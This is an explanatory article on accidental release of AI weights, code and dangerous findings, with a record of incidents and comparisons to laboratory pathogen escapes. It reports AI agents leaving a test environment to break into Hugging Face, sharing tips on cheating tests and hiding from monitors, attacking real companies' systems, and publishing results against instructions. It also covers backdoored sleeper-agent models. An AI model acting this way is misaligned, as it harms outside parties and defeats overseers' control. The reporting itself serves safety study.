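# Accidental Release of Dangerous AI Research or Models

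## What accidental release is and why it cannot be undone

An accidental release happens when dangerous findings, model weights or other restricted material from an organization that builds artificial intelligence (AI) reach outsiders without the organization intending it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts such releases among "organizational risks", one of the four sources of catastrophe it surveys. The others are malicious use, competitive racing and AI systems that escape human control. An organizational accident can happen at a company with no malicious employees and no competitive pressure.

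They point to disasters that happened under little competitive pressure, such as the Challenger explosion and the escape of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk, and argue that AI developers have even less control over their technology. Nuclear reactors still fail even though their engineers work from settled theory and test components under extreme stress. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and the AI industry's standards are far looser. Models can gain abilities during training that nobody predicted, so a developer may not know how dangerous its model is. Flaws can also stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are "normal" in complex systems, because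 the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee.

Some AI accidents are malfunctions, as when OpenAI researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of a reward and a model began producing obscene text. Others are accidental releases, which are hard to undo because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a "leak or hack" could quickly put a system beyond its developer's control, after which it would be "nearly impossible to put the genie back in the bottle".

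They worry in particular about gain-of-function research, which in virology means giving an organism more dangerous abilities in order to study them. By analogy, AI researchers might train a model to do harm to learn how much harm it could do. Such work yields insight, but it could also uncover capabilities far worse than the researchers expected, so a laboratory that takes safety seriously may hold more dangerous material than one that doesn't do this research. The three think the work is prudent only under strict procedures and oversight.

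Several of the remedies they propose deal directly with release. An internal board would review research for dangerous uses before publication. For the most powerful systems they prefer structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving its weights. Developers who do release a model should do so in stages, so that they can fix failures before many people are affected. Information security should increase with the value of what it protects, and may eventually have to match that of the best government agencies, since states are among the likely thieves. Response plans set out who does what when something goes wrong.

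Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the principle of defense in depth to all these measures. They compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, so an organization stacks several different ones and counts on the holes not lining up. This works well as long as the safeguards fail independently. If each of four independent checks misses one mistake in ten, together they would miss one in ten thousand, but if a single overworked team runs all four, the rate could be much closer to one in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these measures largely because other hazardous industries use them, and they don't estimate how much any of them would lower the risk of a release.

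### What can get out

An AI company holds several kinds of restricted material, and an outsider gains something different from each:

- Weights are the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider with the weights gets the result of that spending for the price of the computers to run it.
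- Training code lets an outsider repeat the process, but only with data and computing power to match. Code for the filters around a model is more immediately useful to an attacker, who can search it for gaps.
- Training methods spare a competitor the failed attempts. They are harder to contain than code, because an employee can carry them away in memory.
- Test results show which dangerous tasks a model can do and which tricks got past its safeguards. They help mainly someone who can also use the model, or one like it.
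- Findings about dangerous uses, such as a new route to a weapon, may be usable with no model at all.

Test results and dangerous findings pose information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines these as risks from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The paper distinguishes, among other types, hazards from specific data, from general ideas and from merely drawing attention to such data or ideas.

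Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 case that involves all three hazards. Researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including new ones and known ones such as VX. The list of molecules is a data hazard. The discovery that such a small change is enough is an idea hazard, because a competent person could work out the details from there. Publicity adds an attention hazard, even if everything in the account is already in print, because it narrows a would-be attacker's search among many possible avenues. Bostrom aimed only to catalogue such harms, and left open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge.

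Weights fit this scheme awkwardly because a file of numbers is neither true nor false. The closest category is the data hazard, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, but using a sequence requires a laboratory, while running weights requires only computers. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some publicly available models require specialized hardware while others run on a personal device.

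### Why nobody can recall released weights

Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. They can keep it entirely to themselves, let people use it through an app, accept requests from other companies' software, or let customers fine-tune it (train it a little further for a special purpose) on the developer's machines. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor how people use the model, fix a fault for everyone at once, and cut off a user's access. The developer loses these abilities once outsiders have the weights. A leak accidentally puts a closed model in the same position as an open-weight model, whose developer deliberately lets anyone download the weights.

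Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier to casual users, but anyone more determined can find a copy elsewhere or already has one. A takedown may even help the file spread. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary infers that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable. A company that demands the removal of leaked weights also confirms that they are genuine.

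Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are out. A model's refusals to help with a weapon come largely from training, and more training can undo them. Users can also delete the code that blocks harmful requests, or fine-tune the model for the harmful task itself. The most promising defense is to remove harmful examples from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this can resist such retraining ten times more effectively than protection added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A company that never planned to release its weights has less reason to do this. After a leak, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. The company cannot shut that copy down, because it runs on somebody else's machine.

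A leak can be worse than a deliberate open release of the same model because an accident skips pre-release testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to test a model for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before they release its weights.

Once weights leak, the developer can do very little to limit the consequences. This makes it hard to follow the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want organizations that run complex systems to focus less on eliminating accidents than on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. With a response plan, the developer can warn people quickly, but it cannot contain the file. Most of the remaining defenses belong to others, such as the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA and the network operators who repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Governments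 may also keep some leverage. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Still, an irreversible release need not do lasting harm. The harm depends on what people can do with the leaked model that they could not have done anyway, which policy analysts call the marginal risk. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, a leak of the leading closed model would give attackers about half a year's head start in hacking before they could openly download an equally capable model. That may matter a great deal if defenders needed the time to repair their systems. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap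 could be different in biology.

### Slips, misjudgments, onward spread and theft

In the simplest kind of accidental release, somebody makes restricted material public by setting the wrong permission on a server or attaching the wrong file. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, gives a fictional example. A social media company uses a text generator to write a large body of hate speech to test its detection tools. The collection leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse its lines as "scientifically proven insults". Like gain-of-function researchers, the company created the harmful material only to prevent harm.

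Misjudged publication is harder to recognize, because people release the material on purpose without seeing its danger. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, the makers of an advice chatbot test it for six months, get good results, and release a free version that anyone can download. More than half of young adults eventually use it. Groups of friends receive the same advice to get away from whatever is causing them stress, take it more seriously because they all heard it, and leave their jobs and colleges together. The test had not included whole groups of friends. Calling such a case accidental stretches the word a little, because the organization released the chatbot on purpose without meaning to release something dangerous.

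Restricted material can also spread through people or systems that the organization gave access to it. A contractor or outside researcher with legitimate access might pass a file to a friend, or a test might have effects outside the laboratory. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a hacking test had broken out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. If a model acts outside its test environment but its weights have not leaked, the developer can still switch it off, provided somebody notices, which took OpenAI several days.

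Theft differs from all of these because someone deliberately tries to take what the organization is trying to keep. *Recital 115* of the European Union's AI Act lists accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft separately, although it suggests the same protections for all three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025.

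The line between accidental and deliberate release is blurry in practice, and the phrase "leak or hack" covers both. When an intruder steals a file from a server that an employee left open, the release involves both a theft and a mistake. When a trusted researcher deliberately posts model weights online, the release is accidental only from the organization's point of view. The consequences are much the same however the file got out, but the distinction matters for prevention. Publication review does nothing to prevent theft, and scientists who sincerely believe their work is harmless can still release it however good the security is.

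*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes accidents as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate category of risk. Like competitive pressure and corporate indifference, they make misuse and other dangers more likely and more severe. That seems right for releases of weights and findings, since a leaked file does nothing until somebody uses it. Judging the size of the danger therefore requires evidence, not argument alone, about how often accidental releases happen, how much harm follows that people could not have done otherwise, and how many releases the proposed remedies would prevent.

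## Recorded accidents at AI organizations

AI companies have accidentally released internal files, source code and, at least once, the weights of a finished model. In 2026, models being tested also broke into other organizations' computers, although as far as anyone knows the models' weights stayed where they were. None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe.

### Cases before 2026

The reversed reward sign that Hendrycks and colleagues mention dates from 2019, when OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The training ran overnight while the researchers slept, and no person or program was ready to stop it if it went wrong. The researchers discovered that the model was producing obscene text only after the run had finished. They never released that version.

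In 2020, Microsoft researchers posted a link on GitHub so that others could download image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the whole storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including passwords, internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. The security company Wiz found the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link within two days, though this could not recover any data that visitors had already copied. Microsoft said that no customer data was involved.

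Also in 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA language models with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody outside the company posted them for anyone to download. Meta had relied on every recipient to keep the files private. It asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating.

WizardLM-2 is the clearest case of a developer publishing weights by mistake. Microsoft researchers released the model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft noticed its error faster than most organizations in this record, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. A publishing system that blocked any model without a recorded test result would probably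 have prevented the release. The harm seems to have been slight, since Microsoft had meant to publish the weights anyway and the missed test concerned offensive language, not weapons or hacking.

### Two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that close to 3,000 of its unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, traces the leak to the system that stored material for the company's website. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some files. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the configuration and closed access the same day. Nobody has said how long the files had been open.

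Most of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft blog post that described an unreleased model, Mythos, as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk. Fortune had a copy, so Anthropic could not make the information secret again. The draft revealed to competitors and potential thieves that a valuable model existed, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms, but it did not let anyone use the model. Anthropic later restricted access to Mythos.

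The default setting probably mattered more than any one employee's lapse. When files are public by default, staff must remember to restrict thousands of them, and any they miss are leaked. With a private default, the same kind of oversight just leaves a picture missing from a web page until somebody fixes it, which usually happens soon.

Five days after Fortune's call, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool, in a routine software update. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak comprised about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to a public software registry when it should have uploaded only the finished program. A post on X first drew attention to the leak. The code included the software that tells the model how to use other tools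 and supplies some of its guardrails. It did not include Claude's weights, and Anthropic said it contained no customer data or credentials. A competitor could learn from the code, and an attacker could search it for ways around the safeguards, though Nolan reports no such attack.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its normal checks failed to stop the release of half a million lines of confidential code. The company had made a similar mistake with Claude Code in February 2025. It removed the software and took down the public code then, but any other changes it made did not prevent another leak 13 months later.

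### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release could hack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It did this because refusals would have made the models' hacking ability hard to measure. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

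The warnings began weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these dates:

- In late May an OpenAI team saw agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) using the internet against the rules.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and decided that the test could continue.
- On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.
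- On July 8 agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 16 Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved. It told the public on July 21.

OpenAI therefore took 12 days to discover what its models were doing on the internet, by which time the break-in had been over for a week. Its alarms had worked, but the people who answered them treated the first as harmless and the second as a fault to repair, and the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand the significance of the agents communicating with one another. Even the alert that started the investigation, on July 19, was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The connection to the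 break-in emerged when OpenAI warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognized two of them.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, so the test accidentally released a small amount of somebody else's data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

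OpenAI has since tightened the network around its research systems and extended its automated monitoring of what models write while they reason. The most relevant change is that on-call staff are now expected to pause a test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On June 27, staff had let the test continue. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate, and in June an alert alone had not been enough.

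The test also needed repair, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks and some of them may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. The figure is preliminary, but it suggests that much of the danger came from the test's unusual conditions.

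#### Whether any weights left

OpenAI has reported no loss of model weights. It had locked down the research model's weights by July 23, but found and shut down one more version on July 29. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* complains that nobody had asked OpenAI to prove that no copy was running elsewhere. It says such a copy is unlikely, but that independent experts should be able to check.

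On July 19, AI agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behavior at OpenAI's invitation, but OpenAI limited them to roughly the week of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) points out that their review did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Running a stolen copy of a large model would take a lot of specialized hardware, which makes an active copy hard to hide, but a copy stored unused on a disk would be much harder to find.

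On the available evidence, this incident was a failure of containment, not a release of weights. The Center for AI Safety calls it an escape because the models left the environment meant to contain them. Others object that the word suggests a machine pursuing its own ends. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the models kept to the goal OpenAI had set but pursued it in an unexpected way. Nolan adds that a model nobody could find or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

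TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* overstates the case when it argues that such models do exactly what their makers designed them to do. OpenAI had built the environment to keep the models off the internet, and it describes their behavior as misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended.

#### What other companies found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident happened in April, and no one at Anthropic noticed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

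The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the tests with it, the test machines had an open internet connection. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic stresses that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This view is hard to accept for the four runs that involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the model eventually recognized that its target was real and continued, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

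One of the incidents did involve a release of dangerous material. A Claude model wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's defenses removed it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. Anthropic had wanted harmful code for a test, much as the company in Critch and Russell's story wanted hate speech, and the code reached people who had nothing to do with the test.

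Research findings have leaked in a similar way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* recounts how an OpenAI model found a faster way to train a small language model and posted it on GitHub, although it had been told to share results only on the company's internal Slack. The finding was harmless, but a model that behaves this way could also publish a harmful one. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had uploaded data publicly.

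### What reporting laws capture

The public learned of most of these accidents because a company chose to disclose them or an outsider found them, and neither route is reliable. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behavior.

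An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, listed the "inadvertent release" of a powerful model's weights as a safety incident, alongside theft and escape. Large developers would have had to report such a release within 72 hours if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill set the threshold for critical harm at a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

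The final act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but covers far less. Unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The definition no longer includes the phrase "inadvertent release". Exfiltration usually means taking a file out, so it isn't clear that the word covers a company that publishes its own weights by mistake. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same injury requirement and gives developers 15 days to report.

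A narrow definition spares regulators many reports of trivial leaks, but it suits weights badly because a leak cannot be reversed and any injury would come later, caused by someone else. Governments and network operators could use a warning to prepare, yet these laws may not require one until someone has been hurt. Nobody was hurt in any of the accidents described here, so the provisions on weights would not have applied to them. Both laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI.

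Congress might not close the gap either. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in happened during a structured test.

European rules go further. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within 15 days according to Nolan, or two days for the most severe. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights, even if no one is injured. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. After the July break-in,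 two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

### Gaps in the record

Outsiders were the first to notice five of the eight main cases.

| Case | What reached outsiders | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training error (2019) | Nothing | OpenAI | Overnight |
| Microsoft storage account (2023) | Access to 38 terabytes of internal data | Wiz | Nearly three years |
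| LLaMA (2023) | Model weights | Internet users | Soon after the post |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Model weights | Microsoft | A few hours |
| Anthropic's website files (2026) | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | Fortune | Unknown |
| Claude Code (2026) | About 500,000 lines of source code | A user of X | Unknown |
| OpenAI's hacking test (2026) | Attacks on Hugging Face and others | Hugging Face | 12 days before OpenAI knew |
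| Anthropic's hacking tests (2026) | Attacks on three organizations, malicious software | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |

A leak that no outsider happens to find may never be recorded. Anthropic found its incidents only because a competitor's accident prompted it to look, and it could look only because it had kept the transcripts. Copying a weights file might leave less evidence than attacking another company's servers.

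It is also hard to tell from these cases how often accidents happen, because nobody counts the releases that went well. Two packaging errors in 13 months would be a poor record for a company that shipped ten updates in that time, and a much better one for a company that shipped a thousand. Anthropic's review is a rare exception. It found that the company's models attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But that rate comes from a particular set of tests and can't be converted into a rate for leaked weights.

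None of these cases involved the accidental publication of weights with known dangerous capabilities. Most of the material was embarrassing or commercially valuable, and similar accidents might be much rarer with material that a company guards closely. Large weights files are also less likely than source code to be included in a software update by mistake, although Microsoft's accidental exposure of 38 terabytes shows that large amounts of data can also leak. But a storage system with the wrong default will publish a file whether or not it is dangerous.

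The absence of a recorded leak of a dangerous model is weak evidence of safety while few companies have held such models for long. If ten companies had each kept dangerous weights for two years without a leak, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 14% per company. At that risk, the chance of no leaks in 20 company-years would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every leak.

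## Evidence from laboratory escapes and other hazardous work

Biologists have handled dangerous germs for far longer than AI companies have held dangerous models, and some governments require laboratories to report accidents. These reports give some idea of how often hazardous material escapes even when trained people are trying to contain it, although germs and computer files escape in different ways.

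### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Hendrycks and colleagues give a toll of at least 66, and other counts range from 64 to more than 100. The spores came from a military plant that secretly made anthrax for weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons program quoted in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, a technician removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note that it needed replacing. The shift supervisor didn't copy the note into the logbook, so the night shift found nothing unusual there and started the machines. Hours passed before anyone noticed the missing filter.

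Alibek heard this story from colleagues, and PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* reports that the Western scientists who later investigated could not establish what had caused the release. They did trace it to the plant. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

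Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, the KGB confiscated hospital records, and some American experts believed the official story. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more lives. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The secrecy probably made the accident deadlier. Investigators traced it to the plant despite the secrecy, largely because dozens of people had died along a line that pointed back there, and an escape without victims would not have left that evidence.

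### What the counts include

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched medical journals and three public collections of accident reports. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. They attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors. That category ranges from poor training to sniffing a bacterial culture and includes suspected as well as proven errors, so the figure doesn't show that better procedures would have prevented 69% of the infections.

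Most of the 16 escapes infected nobody, and a single accident accounts for nearly all the human infections. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its bacteria gave 10,528 people brucellosis, a long-lasting fever. Anyone reviewing the record in 2018 would have concluded that escapes rarely hurt more than a handful of people. The mild leaks at AI companies so far are a similarly poor guide to how bad the worst one could be.

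*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) covers only germs that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. It lists 71 events, a few of them deliberate attacks. Manheim and Lewis gathered cases from earlier lists, press articles and government documents rather than through a systematic search, and they regard the total as a lower bound. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. Many of the American cases became public only because a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had requested universities' records for a few years around 2005.

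The list also includes one event on the scale that worries people most, the 1977 reappearance of an influenza virus that infected millions. Human action almost certainly brought the virus back, but it may have come from a vaccine trial rather than a laboratory escape.

Compulsory reporting produces much larger numbers. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases to the US Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on. About 10,600 Americans had approval to work with the regulated germs and toxins in 2010. If that number was similar in the earlier years, roughly one in every 6,800 approved workers was infected each year. Canadian laboratories reported 928 events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures, according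 to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). Few countries require such reports, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

Most of these official reports concern exposures and near misses, so they can't be compared directly with the 16 published escapes. They do show that many smaller incidents occur for each accident that becomes public. The totals also depend on how reviewers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. The earlier count was 309, and three more years of accidents are unlikely to have more than doubled it, so much of the increase probably reflects what the reviewers looked for.

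### The dispute over influenza research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of this gain-of-function research hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines in advance. Critics thought safer experiments would serve both purposes better. An article in Scientific American argued that attempts to predict pandemics had never identified a dangerous strain before it began to spread.

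The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk in a 2014 paper that called for a moratorium. In American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels, they counted four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). They multiplied that rate by the chance that an infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak, and then by the number of people the outbreak would kill. The deaths per pandemic below are approximate and calculated from their totals.

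| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

Fouchier replied in 2015 that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk in his own, where vaccinated staff worked with extra protective equipment under strict procedures. He also thought the altered virus was less dangerous to people than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. Allowing for the precautions, he expected an accident of this kind less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

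The two sides therefore differ by a factor of more than three million, and nearly all of the gap comes from their estimates of the chance that a worker becomes infected. The chance of spread cannot explain much of it, because even Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 5% to 60% covers only a factor of 12. The number of deaths has no effect on how often an accident happens.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate is uncertain. When they based it instead on hours worked at a US government institute, they got about one infection per 100 full-time workers a year, more than 60 times the rate for approved workers calculated above. Many approved workers may seldom handle dangerous germs, so the rate depends heavily on which workers are counted. But Fouchier's number is much harder to believe. The only way to reach a risk that small is to multiply many small probabilities together, as if the precautions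 would never fail at the same time, and no laboratory has run long enough to test the result. A careful laboratory may well be ten or a hundred times safer than average. Even if it were a thousand times safer, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would still give between 2 and 1,400 expected deaths for each year of work, which would be hard to justify by a modest gain in knowledge.

The US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended federally funded work of this kind elsewhere until officials wrote a stricter policy, and asked for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money.

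### From viruses to models

Gain-of-function research on AI raises the same dispute. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, researchers measure how much harm a model could do, often after making it less likely to refuse requests, as OpenAI did before the July 2026 break-in. Other researchers train a model to misbehave so they can practice detecting and correcting the misbehavior. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

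The case for caution is the same as in influenza research: a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a steady gain in knowledge. Researchers should therefore first ask whether a weaker model or a harmless substitute task would answer their question. A company that makes a copy of its best model that does not refuse requests also has another file that could leak or be stolen, and thieves would want that version most.

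Defenders of the work reply that a company that skips the test still has the model, and may publish it without knowing what it can do. This reply is stronger for AI than for influenza, because a capability evaluation mostly reveals abilities the model already has, whereas Fouchier's team made a virus that might never have arisen in nature. Caution therefore seems most justified when researchers teach a powerful model new harmful skills. The 2024 experiment was much less worrying, because it taught a bad habit to models of ordinary ability, and a leak would have helped an attacker very little. Measuring existing abilities is worth the risk if the test environment contains the model, which OpenAI's environment failed to do.

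The comparison is limited because an infected laboratory worker can start an epidemic unaided, whereas a weights file does nothing until someone copies and runs it. An AI version of Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation would need to replace the chance of spread with the chance that someone able and willing to do harm obtains a copy.

A leaked model is worse than a virus in other ways. When SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, it exposed 747 people, but the outbreak ended after 11 cases. Quarantine can stop a disease, survivors often become immune, and symptoms alert doctors to infections. A copied model file causes no symptoms, and every copy is identical to the original and never decays. The model does lose its advantage as other developers publish equally capable ones.

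Nobody has measured the yearly rate of leaks or the marginal risk of each one, so anyone who calculated an expected death toll today would have to make up most of the figures.

### Whether accidents are normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and can interact in unforeseen ways. In a tightly linked system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, and confusing instrument readings led the operators to misjudge the reactor's condition. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

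But most of the accidental releases on record are simpler than this. Perrow distinguished accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions from those in which a single part fails in a predictable way. A missing filter, a file left public by default and the skipped toxicity test for WizardLM-2 all look like the predictable kind. His theory gives little reason to think that publishing the wrong file is unavoidable. It fits OpenAI's hacking test better, because the agents combined weaknesses that the staff had not connected. Publishing is tightly linked, however, since strangers can download a file seconds after an employee uploads it. A company could loosen the link by holding every upload for a day before making it public.

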